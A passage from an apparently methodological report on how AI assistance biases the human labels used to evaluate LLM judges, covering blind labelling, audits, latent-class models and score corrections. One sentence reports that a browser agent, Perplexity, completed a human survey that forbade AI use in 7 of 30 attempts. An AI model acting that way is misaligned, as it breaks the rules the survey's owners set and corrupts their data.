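On the case that the AI got wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. After the first group saw the assessment, only 43% of their answers were right, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. Judging first therefore protects only the first label, and a team that overwrites it with the revised label loses most of the benefit.

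Only 25 of the 150 people endorsed the AI's wrong assessment. Most of the others who erred at that step chose "medium". In the support task, an equivalent error would be an assessor moving from "no support" to "partial support" because the judge chose "full support". The two labels still wouldn't match, but their scores would be closer on a scale that gives half a point for partial support.

Duolingo's *WhoSaidIt* project used this order for its labels of speakers' attributes, partly because of the findings of Schroeder and colleagues. One annotator per language labelled the items before considering any model's output. But the separation was incomplete, because GPT-4o had helped the experts work out the labelling guidelines, and a senior expert later reviewed random items and some on which a model and the annotator disagreed. The senior expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear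 evidence against it. The project then used the labels to test four models, including GPT-4.1, which comes from the same developer as GPT-4o.

The main drawback is that people have to read everything unaided, and their mistakes stay in the first labels. How much accuracy a team gives up is unclear. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, people who saw a correct AI assessment before judging did much better than those who judged alone, but there was no significant difference in the second.

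### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can find evidence and leave the conclusion to the rater, who then has no verdict to copy. The best support for this design is the experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which quotations alone helped inexperienced raters without making them worse at judging the cases the assistant got wrong.

The assistant can still leave out the decisive line of a source when it selects quotations. Teams can reduce this risk by highlighting the quotations within the full source, so raters can read the surrounding text. When the task involves searching for evidence, the judge should do its own search. Teams should also record which quotations each rater saw, so they can later check whether the labels were wrong where the assistant missed something.

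This design costs more than pre-filling a verdict because people still have to read and decide. It may also not be worth the money for experienced raters, who showed no clear benefit from the evidence when Jain and colleagues went back to them.

### An assistant that never competes as a judge

A team can exclude the AI assistant from the judges under test. This removes the advantage a judge gets when raters copy its verdicts. That advantage made up about three-fifths of the gain for the parsers that Berzak and colleagues studied. Errors that the assistant and the judge share still count in the judge's favour, and using an assistant from a different model family than the judge reduces them only modestly. The exclusion should also cover close relatives of the assistant and models trained on its outputs.

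The design adds almost nothing to the cost of labelling, but the team can't test its best model as a judge if that model helps the raters, and saving it for judging leaves the raters with a weaker assistant. To avoid this choice, the team can use two models as assistants, each on a random half of the items, and test each as a judge only on the half where the other helped. The errors the two models share would still raise both models' scores.

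### Criteria written by people

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rejects the two usual ways to involve people. The first is to have them verify a model's proposals, which exposes them to anchoring, especially when they are short of time. The second is to send them only the cases where the model has low confidence, but Dietz points out that this leaves its confident mistakes unchecked. Using the approved labels to improve the judge may then teach it those mistakes.

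Labelling without support avoids anchoring, but Dietz argues that it requires people to do tasks they do badly, such as giving a long answer a single score. They get tired, miss details and change their standards as they work. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* makes the same case for a general audience but allows that highly paid assessors such as NIST's are an exception.

Both pieces overstate Agudo and colleagues' result when they cite it as evidence that people blindly agree with a model even when it is wrong. In the first experiment, five in six participants did not endorse the wrong assessment. But many of them still gave the wrong answer after seeing it, so the result supports a weaker objection to verification.

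Dietz proposes that people decide what information a good answer needs and that a model only look for it. Each piece of information is called a nugget. The workflow has three phases:

1. **Creation.** An expert reads answers from several systems, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights important text or writes notes. In one example, the expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and notes that the fruit's popularity has led to more crime. A model turns the note into a question that a good answer should address, and the expert can edit it. The expert also marks each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
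2. **Calibration.** The model looks for the nugget in the systems' answers and shows the expert the matching quotations, with a grade for each. The expert rewords the nugget if it matches too much or too little.
3. **Analysis.** Once the model has checked every answer for every nugget, the expert inspects the resulting ranking. The expert can change the weights of the categories, look at the effect of a single nugget and check that the low-ranked answers really lack useful information.

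The model has no part in choosing which facts matter. This separation is stricter than in the TREC 2025 method, where models drafted the list of facts and assessors edited it. But the model still judges whether an answer contains a nugget, and to measure how often those judgments are correct, a team needs labels that people made without the model's help.

The calibration phase also ties the nuggets to one model, because the expert rewords them until that model finds the intended text. Another model might do worse with the same wording. In the analysis phase, an expert who adjusts the weights until the ranking matches their first impression can't then use the ranking to confirm that impression. If the experts take their nuggets from the systems' answers, they may leave out information that every system missed.

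Experts also have to write new nuggets for every query. Dietz describes a prototype but reports no experiment comparing its results with those of other methods, so the case for the design rests mostly on argument. The design suits long answers best. In the support task, the criterion is already fixed and the remaining work is matching, which Dietz gives to the model.

### Answers fixed in advance

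A team can sometimes know the right answer without asking raters, by planting an error in a sound answer, using questions with established answers, or running a program against a set of tests. This leaves no rater for the judge to influence. Huang et al. and Beck et al. used planted errors to measure people's accuracy, and the same kind of item can measure a judge's.

The weakness of planted errors is that they cover some kinds of error poorly. A wrong date is easy to plant and fairly easy to spot, but a subtle misreading of a source is neither, so a judge may do much better on planted errors than on natural ones. If a model writes the planted errors, the process also depends on a model again, and that model may produce the kinds of error that it and similar judges recognise easily.

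Even with an established reference answer, someone still has to decide whether a response matches it when the answers are long or worded differently. People can usually make this judgement more reliably than they can solve the problem themselves, but a team that gives it to a model needs to check the model's decisions.

### Assisted labels for training, unaided labels for testing

A team can use assisted labels to train or tune a judge if it tests the judge only on labels that raters made without assistance. The judge may learn some of the assistant's mistakes, but they will count as mistakes in the test unless the raters happened to make them too.

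*Knowing Before Saying* (2025), a study of whether signals inside a language model can predict the success of its reasoning, used a similar split. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers for training and validation, and master's students labelled the test answers using reference answers. GPT-4o mini's labels matched the students' on 90.9% to 94.8% of the test items, depending on the dataset. A predictor that reproduced GPT-4o mini's labels perfectly would therefore have scored between 91% and 95% on this test, but 100% on a test that GPT-4o mini had labelled. For a second language model, the researchers used GPT-4o mini's labels for the test answers too, and they advise caution about those results.

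The training and test items should not overlap, and different people should label each set, since raters who have worked with an assistant may have picked up its standards. The team should also avoid repeatedly tuning the judge against the test labels. The validation set, which guides choices such as the prompt, can contain assisted labels. The team may then pick a judge that resembles the assistant, but the test will still measure that judge fairly.

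This design is probably the best value of the six for most teams. A test set can be much smaller than a training set, and the team pays for unaided reading only on the test set, where independence matters.

### Raters who consult a chatbot without permission

Any design that relies on unaided labels fails if raters secretly use a chatbot. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first estimates in June 2023, that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) had used a language model to summarise text. A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated the share at about a third on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Asking workers directly not to use a model and showing them the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6%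 to 15.9%.

More recent figures vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk of using a language model, mainly because of how the participants had copied and pasted text. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed chatbot use, and six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data without marking them or treating them differently.

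The problem extends to people who rate AI systems for a living. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said that it bans language models and immediately removes anyone it catches using them. Cox relied largely on anonymous contractors and internal documents, so we can't tell from the report how common the practice is.

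The estimates from Veselovsky and colleagues and from Xu and Malkin cover written answers. Raters who only click on labels have less work to avoid, but a copied label is much harder to detect than a copied answer. As a rough illustration, suppose a judge and the raters are each right on 80% of items with two possible labels, and their errors are independent. They would agree on 68% of items. If raters secretly copied 8% of their labels from the judge, agreement would rise to 71%, and if they copied 84%, it would reach 95%. The labels would still be 80% accurate either way, so checking the raters against items with known answers might reveal nothing unusual.

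Common precautions help only partly:

- **Asking raters not to use AI.** When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, which is too small a change to be conclusive.
- **Blocking copy and paste.** On MTurk, Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% of responses were poor, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. They recommend allowing copying and recording it instead.
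- **Asking raters afterwards.** None of the Prolific participants admitted using a model, including those whom Xu and Malkin suspected.
- **Looking for unusually fast work.** Nearly two-thirds of the researchers who had noticed chatbot use gave speed as a sign of it. But Xu and Malkin's suspected users typically took longer than other participants, although the difference wasn't significant.

AI agents that operate a web browser could make copying and pasting unnecessary. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave three of these agents a version of the survey that asked people not to use AI. Claude and Gemini each refused in all 30 attempts, but Perplexity finished the survey in 7 of 30.

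*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical check for tasks with no written answers. A chatbot first labels the items, and the check then compares raters within each group of items that received the same chatbot label. Among the sentences the chatbot marked as supported, for example, two careful raters will tend to reject the same few. The check measures how much more often two raters' labels match on the same sentence than on two different sentences. A rater who copied the chatbot will have marked every sentence in the group as supported, and so will score about zero.

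Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing some real raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. A genuine rater outscored a cheat 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the dataset. The check worked best when it used the same model as the cheats, but in practice a team would have to guess which model that was. The check should also become less effective as chatbots improve, because if the chatbot is nearly always right, honest raters will agree with it too and will also score close to zero. Dropping them would remove people for agreeing with the judge, which would make a good judge look worse.

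Supervised raters may be the simplest answer, and they don't have to cost more than crowd workers. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowd workers cost about $41 per 100 examples. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers, mostly because of inattention and poor quality, which raised the cost to $93 per 100 usable examples, compared with $69 for local students.

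### A protocol for the source-support task

Suppose a team wants to compare how well several judges decide whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it, and also wants labels for training a new judge. The team could combine most of the designs as follows.

| Step | Who acts | What they see | What the team records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team | The full pool of sentence-passage pairs | A random test set, a separate training set and the rules for choosing them |
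| 2 | Judges | Each test sentence and its full passage | Verdicts, prompts and model versions, hidden from raters |
| 3 | Two raters, separately | The same sentence and passage, with no system names or model output | Each rater's label, the words that decided it, time taken and any copying |
| 4 | A third rater, if the two disagree | The sentence, passage and both raters' labels and chosen words | The final test label and the reason for it |
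| 5 | Other raters, on the training pairs | The pair alone, then the assistant's quotations from the passage | The label before and after help, and the quotations |

The team chooses the test pairs before running the judges, so no judge affects which pairs it is tested on. In the fourth step, the third rater settles disagreements between people. The judge's verdict therefore doesn't affect which labels change, which avoids the bias that arises when someone reviews only the labels that disagree with the judge.

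The raters mark the words that decided their verdicts so that the third rater can see why the others disagreed, and to make it harder to copy a bare verdict from a chatbot. A rater could still ask the chatbot for the words as well, so the team should supervise the raters if it can.

The team also adds pairs with planted errors to the test set. For example, it might change the date in a sentence that a passage clearly supports, then have a person confirm that the passage contradicts the new version. These pairs show whether raters and judges catch errors of that kind. The team reports results on them separately because planted errors are easier to catch than many natural ones.

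The assistant in the fifth step comes from a different model family and isn't one of the judges. The team uses the labels from this step only for training, so the test labels would be free of the assistant's influence even if it were a judge. In that case, though, a judge trained on the assisted labels might have learned to resemble it.

At the students' rate, two labels for each of 1,000 test pairs would cost about $1,400, although reading a passage probably takes longer than interpreting a pronoun. A team that can't afford this can label a smaller audit sample without AI help and use it to estimate the bias in the assisted labels.

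The published results should let readers work out how the judge could have influenced the labels. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators, urges researchers to describe their annotators, report how well they agree and publish their labels. It warns that a model can look good simply because researchers compared it with weak annotators. High agreement means less if the annotators had a model's help, so the team should also publish:

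- every rater's first label, as well as the final one
- whether raters saw any model's output, and if so, which model it came from and exactly what they saw
- whether a model helped to choose the items or write the guidelines
- the rules on using chatbots, how the team enforced them and how many raters it removed.

Logs of typing and browsing can contain private information, so the team should tell raters about the logging in advance and publish only summaries. It may also withhold some test pairs so that developers can't train future judges on them.

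### When unaided people can't judge the output

Huang and colleagues found that even specialists working in their own fields are unreliable without help on some tasks. If raters are right on half the items in a task with two possible labels, and their errors are independent of the judge's, any judge will agree with them on 50% of items. Their labels, though independent, therefore can't be used to distinguish a judge that is 99% accurate from one that is 60% accurate.

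A team's first option is to give labellers better help that doesn't come from a language model, such as more time, an ordinary search engine or a colleague with the right expertise. Krumdick and colleagues did this for their finance professionals, but such help can be very expensive.

People may also be able to judge an output in parts when they can't judge it as a whole. But someone has to choose the parts well, which GPT-5-mini sometimes failed to do in work by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues. Experts could choose them instead, but an argument can still fail even when each step looks sound to the person who checked it.

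Another option is to test the judge on similar problems with known answers and assume the result carries over. That assumption is weakest for the hardest problems, which are the least likely to have known answers.

If a model has to help raters, it is safest to have it point out specific flaws that they can confirm without trusting it. If the model finds an input that crashes a program, a rater can run the program and watch it crash, even if they could never have found that input themselves. Similarly, if the model points to a line deep in a long source, a rater can check that the line contradicts a claim.

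Confirmed flaws in the answers a judge approves can show that the judge is bad, but raters may find no flaws even when it is. Suppose a judge approves 80 of 100 answers, and raters working with an assistant confirm serious flaws in 12 of those 80. The judge was wrong at least 12 times, so its accuracy on the 100 answers is at most 88%. The other 68 approved answers may also contain flaws that both the judge and the assistant missed. Having other models and experts look for flaws could lower the upper limit, but it wouldn't show how far below that limit the judge's true accuracy is.

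## Measuring and correcting the bias that assistance adds

Many teams already have assisted labels and can't afford to redo them. They can still measure how much the assistance changed their judge's score, and sometimes correct for it. The reliable methods need at least a few hundred labels that people made without a model's help.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct method is to have people relabel a random sample of the data unaided, using raters who have seen neither the items nor the assistant's output. Researchers then check whether the judge matches each item's assisted label and whether it matches the unaided one. Dietz and colleagues recommend this comparison for measuring the rubber-stamp effect.

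Suppose a judge agrees with 86% of 5,000 assisted labels, and the team audits 300 of the items.

| | Judge matches unaided label | Judge doesn't match unaided label |
|---|---|---|
| Judge matches assisted label | 198 (66%) | 60 (20%) |
| Judge doesn't match assisted label | 12 (4%) | 30 (10%) |

The judge matches only the assisted label on 20% of items and only the unaided label on 4%, so assistance raised its agreement by 16 points. The margin of error (at 95% confidence) is

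1.96 × √((0.20 + 0.04 − 0.16²) / 300) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 points. Subtracting the 16 points from the full-sample figure leaves 70%.

The 300 unaided labels alone would have given the same 70%, with about the same margin, but comparing them with the assisted labels shows how much assistance shifted the result. The team can also reuse the 300 labels to test any other judge, since running another judge takes no human work.

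The audit raters should come from the same pool as the original raters and follow the same instructions. Otherwise the shift will include differences between the two groups.

The corrected figure still reflects the unaided raters' errors, so it estimates the judge's agreement with unaided labels, not its accuracy. In the two-judge example, judge A was right on 80% of items but agreed with 88% of the assisted labels and 68% of the unaided ones. Subtracting the 20-point shift would replace an accuracy estimate 8 points too high with one 12 points too low.

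It would help to interpret the shift if an expert compared the two labels on the 72 items where they differ, without knowing which label was assisted. If the expert preferred the assisted label on 45 items and the unaided label on 27, assistance made the labels about 6 points more accurate (18 of 300), and some of the judge's gain came from that improvement. To measure the judge's accuracy, a team needs experts to label the whole audit sample.

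A simple random sample is a sensible default for an audit, though teams may want to focus on the items on which a model was unsure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of using a model's stated confidence to choose a sample, estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy on 8,000 exam questions from 200 checked answers. Sampling each confidence band in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 points, slightly better than the 2.8 points expected from simple random sampling. Taking equal numbers from each band gave a typical error of 4.6 points, because too many of the checks went to small bands.

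### Crossing assistants with judges

To measure how much of a judge's gain came from having been the assistant, a team can have several models each assist on a separate set of labels, then score every model as a judge against every set. Auditing only one judge doesn't reveal that amount. The figures in this invented example are percentages of agreement.

| Labels made with | Judge P | Judge Q | Judge R |
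|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70 | 72 | 66 |
| Assistant P | 84 | 79 | 70 |
| Assistant Q | 77 | 86 | 70 |
| Assistant R | 74 | 76 | 80 |

On the diagonal, where the same model was both assistant and judge, each model scored 14 points higher against the assisted labels than against the unaided ones. Elsewhere the average gain was 5 points, so the tool-specific gain is 9 points. The comparison is fair because both averages include each model equally often as assistant and as judge. An assistant that raises every judge's score, or a judge that scores well with every assistant, therefore affects both averages equally.

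When P assisted and Q judged, or the reverse, the judge's score rose by 7 points, but it rose by only 4 when R was paired with either of them. P and Q may therefore share more errors with each other than with R. More accurate labels could also produce gains off the diagonal, and the table can't separate the two explanations. Berzak and colleagues' parser experiment produced a table of this kind for two tools, and they needed blind rankings of the labels to interpret the gains that the parsers shared.

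Each row needs its own human labels, but adding columns takes little extra work. With 300 items per row, each figure is uncertain by 4 or 5 points. The team can compare rows more precisely by using the same items in every row, as long as different people label them each time.

### Planting wrong suggestions

A team can test how raters treat the assistant's mistakes by adding some on purpose. Dietz and colleagues propose mixing randomly flipped or deliberately misleading labels into the suggestions and rewarding raters who catch them, an idea they take from vigilance checks in security work. If raters let the planted errors through, their review isn't working.

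The acceptance rate needs a comparison group. Suppose raters accept 35 of 100 wrong suggestions. If other raters label the same 100 items without suggestions and choose the same wrong label on 15 of them, the suggestions account for about 20 of the 35 errors. The team should also count how often raters reject correct suggestions, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

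Randomly flipped labels, like the typing errors in the study by Beck and colleagues, are probably easier to catch than an assistant's real mistakes, so tests that use them will tend to underestimate how often raters accept bad suggestions. A harder and more realistic test would use mistakes the assistant made on items with established answers.

The test can also change the behaviour it measures. Raters who keep finding absurd suggestions will probably become more careful, and a reward for catching errors may make them more careful than they were when producing the original labels. Planting few errors and keeping the usual pay helps limit this. The team also needs to remove the planted items from the reference set afterwards.

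The bias in the judge's score depends on the acceptance rate, how often the assistant is wrong, and how many of the assistant's errors the judge shares. Even an accurate acceptance rate is therefore not enough to calculate the bias.

### Inferring accuracy without the right answers

Statisticians have long used latent-class models to estimate the accuracy of tests when nobody knows the right answers. These models treat each item's true class as hidden (latent) and infer it, along with each rater's error rates, from the pattern of agreement. They are attractive to a team with no trustworthy labels, but most of them assume that raters make errors independently, which is no longer true when AI assists the human raters.

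*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate the error rates of two tests by using both in two populations, one where the disease is more common than in the other. There are six unknowns: two error rates for each test, and the share of people with the disease in each population. Cross-tabulating the two tests' results gives three independent frequencies per population, or six in all, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns.

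They tried it on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group were infected, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. The researchers who supplied the sanatorium data had measured the miss rates directly, on 362 patients with culture-confirmed disease, and found 3.0% and 3.3%. For AI judges, the two populations could be answers from a weak chatbot and a strong one, and the two tests could be the judge and the rater.

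*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) covers several observers and any number of categories. Its algorithm estimates the probable true answers from everyone's responses, giving more weight to observers who seem accurate, then uses those answers to re-estimate each observer's error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

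Both models need errors to be independent once the true answer is fixed. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. A judge and a rater who has read the judge's verdict don't meet that condition.

The two-judge example shows what goes wrong. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each source errs equally often on supported and unsupported sentences. If the errors of two sources with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ are independent, then

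2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

Judge A, judge B and the human labels form three pairs, so their three agreement rates are enough to solve for three accuracies.

| | True accuracy | Inferred with unaided labels | Inferred with labels assisted by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| Judge B | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| Human labels | 80% unaided, 84% assisted | 80% | 96% |

The method recovers every accuracy exactly when the labels are unaided. When A assists the raters, the method treats the high agreement between A and the raters as evidence that both are accurate, and attributes B's disagreements with them to errors by B. The wrong estimates also fit the three agreement rates perfectly, so the team could not detect the error from those rates.

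Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found the same pattern in simulations. They generated results for 500 patients from four similar blood tests and a bacterial culture whose errors were independent of the blood tests' errors. When the blood tests shared errors among infected patients but the model assumed independence, the model underestimated the culture's specificity, and its 95% intervals for that specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of runs. Such a model could likewise underestimate the specificity of an unaided expert compared with a panel of similar judges.

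Torrance-Rynard and Walter (1997), in *Effects of Dependent Errors in the Assessment of Diagnostic-Test Performance*, found that assuming independence often caused relatively little bias, though the bias could be serious when a disease was rare and the tests gave many false positives. In the simulations by Keddie and colleagues, treating the culture as a perfect reference was worse still, because the intervals for its accuracy then never contained the true value.

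A model can include a term for shared errors, but this adds unknowns to estimate. Three sources with two possible labels produce seven independent frequencies, and a model without shared errors already has seven unknowns, so no data is left to estimate the shared errors. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests*, note that classical methods need at least four tests to get a unique answer when errors are shared. A Bayesian model can use fewer tests by adding prior assumptions about the error rates, but its answer may then depend heavily on them.

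Extra AI judges may not solve the problem, because they add correlated errors of their own. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, another kind of automated judge. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and their errors were correlated across the two kinds. From such data, a latent-class model that assumes independent errors could estimate that the judges were accurate and the people weren't, whether or not that was true.

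### Correcting a judge's scores

Some teams care less about the judge than about the system it evaluates. They want to know, for example, what share of a chatbot's sentences the sources support. If they know the judge's error rates, they can use them to correct the judge's pass rate.

Let *p* be the share of outputs that the judge passes, and *θ* the share that deserve to pass. The judge's sensitivity (*se*) is the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity (*sp*) is the share of bad ones it fails. The judge passes some outputs of each kind:

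*p* = *se* × *θ* + (1 − *sp*)(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

*θ* = (*p* + *sp* − 1) / (*se* + *sp* − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI judges. In one of the paper's examples, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity overstates the accuracy of any system that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of any system that is right more often. Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimate sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set of human-labelled outputs, and treat those labels as correct.

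When the labels contain errors, the "sensitivity" measured this way is the share of outputs *labelled* good that the judge passes, and the "specificity" is the share labelled bad that it fails. The first equation still holds exactly, but *θ* is now the share of all outputs that would be labelled good. If the calibration outputs are a random sample of those being scored, the correction therefore returns the pass rate that the reference labels would have given, apart from sampling error. This holds however many errors the judge and the labels share.

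Suppose 70% of a system's sentences should pass, and judge A and the labels are as accurate as in the two-judge example, with errors equally common on good and bad sentences. Judge A then passes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the sentences.

| Calibrated against | A's sensitivity | A's specificity | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Unaided labels (80% accurate) | 74.2% | 57.9% | 62% |
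| Labels assisted by A (84% accurate) | 89.3% | 85.7% | 63.6% |

The assisted labels make A look much better than it is, but they give a slightly better estimate of the system's pass rate because they are slightly more accurate. The corrected score depends on the accuracy of the labels, so a team that only wants to score one system may do better with assisted labels. It shouldn't then quote the sensitivity and specificity from that calibration as evidence that the judge is good, because that claim depends on the labels being independent.

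(Strictly, the corrected score depends on the balance of the labels' errors. If raters wrongly pass as many sentences as they wrongly fail, the labels' pass rate is right even though individual labels are wrong.)

### Carrying the calibration to another system

Calibration is expensive, so teams want to do it once and reuse it. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid for a system with a different true pass rate if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Many rival methods lack this advantage. But the proof assumes that the labels are correct. When they are imperfect, the measured sensitivity and specificity change with the mix of good and bad outputs, even if the judge behaves identically.

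Suppose the team uses the calibrations in the table to score a second system, whose true pass rate is 50%. Judge A passes 50% of that system's sentences. Fresh labels for the second system, whether unaided or assisted, would have given the right pass rate, because wrong passes and wrong fails cancel at 50%. The calibrations from the table instead give 24.6% with unaided labels and 47.6% with assisted ones.

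The reason is the denominator, *se* + *sp* − 1, a measure of judge quality known as Youden's *J*. With a shared calibration,

measured gap between systems = true gap × (true *J* / measured *J*)

Judge A's true *J* is 0.6. Errors in the unaided labels lower its measured *J* to 0.32, so the formula overcorrects and turns a 20-point gap between the systems into 37 points. Errors that raters share with A raise its measured *J* to 0.75, so the formula undercorrects and shrinks the gap to 16 points. If raters copied A entirely, its measured *J* would be 1 and the formula would make no correction. When a calibration is applied to another system, errors in the judge's measured accuracy carry over into that system's scores.

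The judge's real error rates may also differ between systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with established answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The uncorrected scores put it only 13 points behind.

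Separate calibrations helped when Fiedler combined them with prediction-powered inference. The combination put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points. Prediction-powered inference adds the average difference between the labels and the judge's verdicts to the judge's pass rate, much as an audit subtracts the average shift. It also gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative. On mathematics questions, the shared calibration still put Gemma 9 points behind, even though the two models were almost tied and the judge's *J* did not differ clearly between them.

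Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system, with its uncertainty, before sharing a calibration. But this check could be falsely reassuring if the judge helped make the calibration labels. Judge A's measured *J* rose from 0.32 to 0.75 when it assisted with the labels, even though the judge itself had not improved.

### How many labels a judge can save

The purpose of these corrections is to get by with fewer human labels, and the possible saving is smaller than many teams hope. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit for pass-or-fail scores. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated system passes, no unbiased method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge. (The proof covers randomly sampled items and a judge that is right at least half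 the time.)

Suppose a system is right on 90% of items and the judge is right on 85% of both its good and its bad answers. Out of 100 answers, the judge fails 22, but only 8.5 of those are really wrong. Most of its "fail" verdicts are its own mistakes, and the team needs human labels to find out which. The saving depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels:

value of each true label ≤ 1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

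Here *ρ*² is about 0.26, so each true label used with the judge is worth at most 1.35 labels used without it. Dorner and colleagues proved that *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no better than the system it evaluates, which limits the gain to a factor of two.

In the experiments, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving, but it stayed below two for the strongest system. The limit doesn't apply if the judge is clearly better than the system, or if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Better judges don't remove the limit for the newest systems, because those systems may have improved just as much as the judges.

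High agreement between a judge and human labels doesn't guarantee that using the judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another and compared the sensitivity and specificity correction with labelling a random sample by hand. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed for 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking by hand. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been right almost as often as Claude Sonnet 5.

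*The RAT (2026)*, which evaluates systems that retrieve documents before answering, reports a similar result. Researchers added up to 5,000 judge labels to 200 human labels, but the judge wrongly passed so many answers that its labels could not replace even a modest number of human ones.

The limit applies to any easily collected substitute for ground truth, including assisted labels. In the audit example, the best weighting of the 5,000 assisted labels would reduce the margin of error on the judge's agreement with unaided raters only from 5.2 points to 4.9. Adding them to the 300 unaided labels would give about the same precision as having 340 unaided labels.

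Teams that use assisted labels in place of true ones can also overestimate how many true labels a judge saves. On the system with a 70% pass rate, judge A's verdicts make each true label worth at most about 1.5 labels, but the figure appears to be 2.2 when measured against labels that A assisted. A team planning from the higher figure would expect to need 45% as many true labels as it would without a judge, but it would actually need at least 68%.
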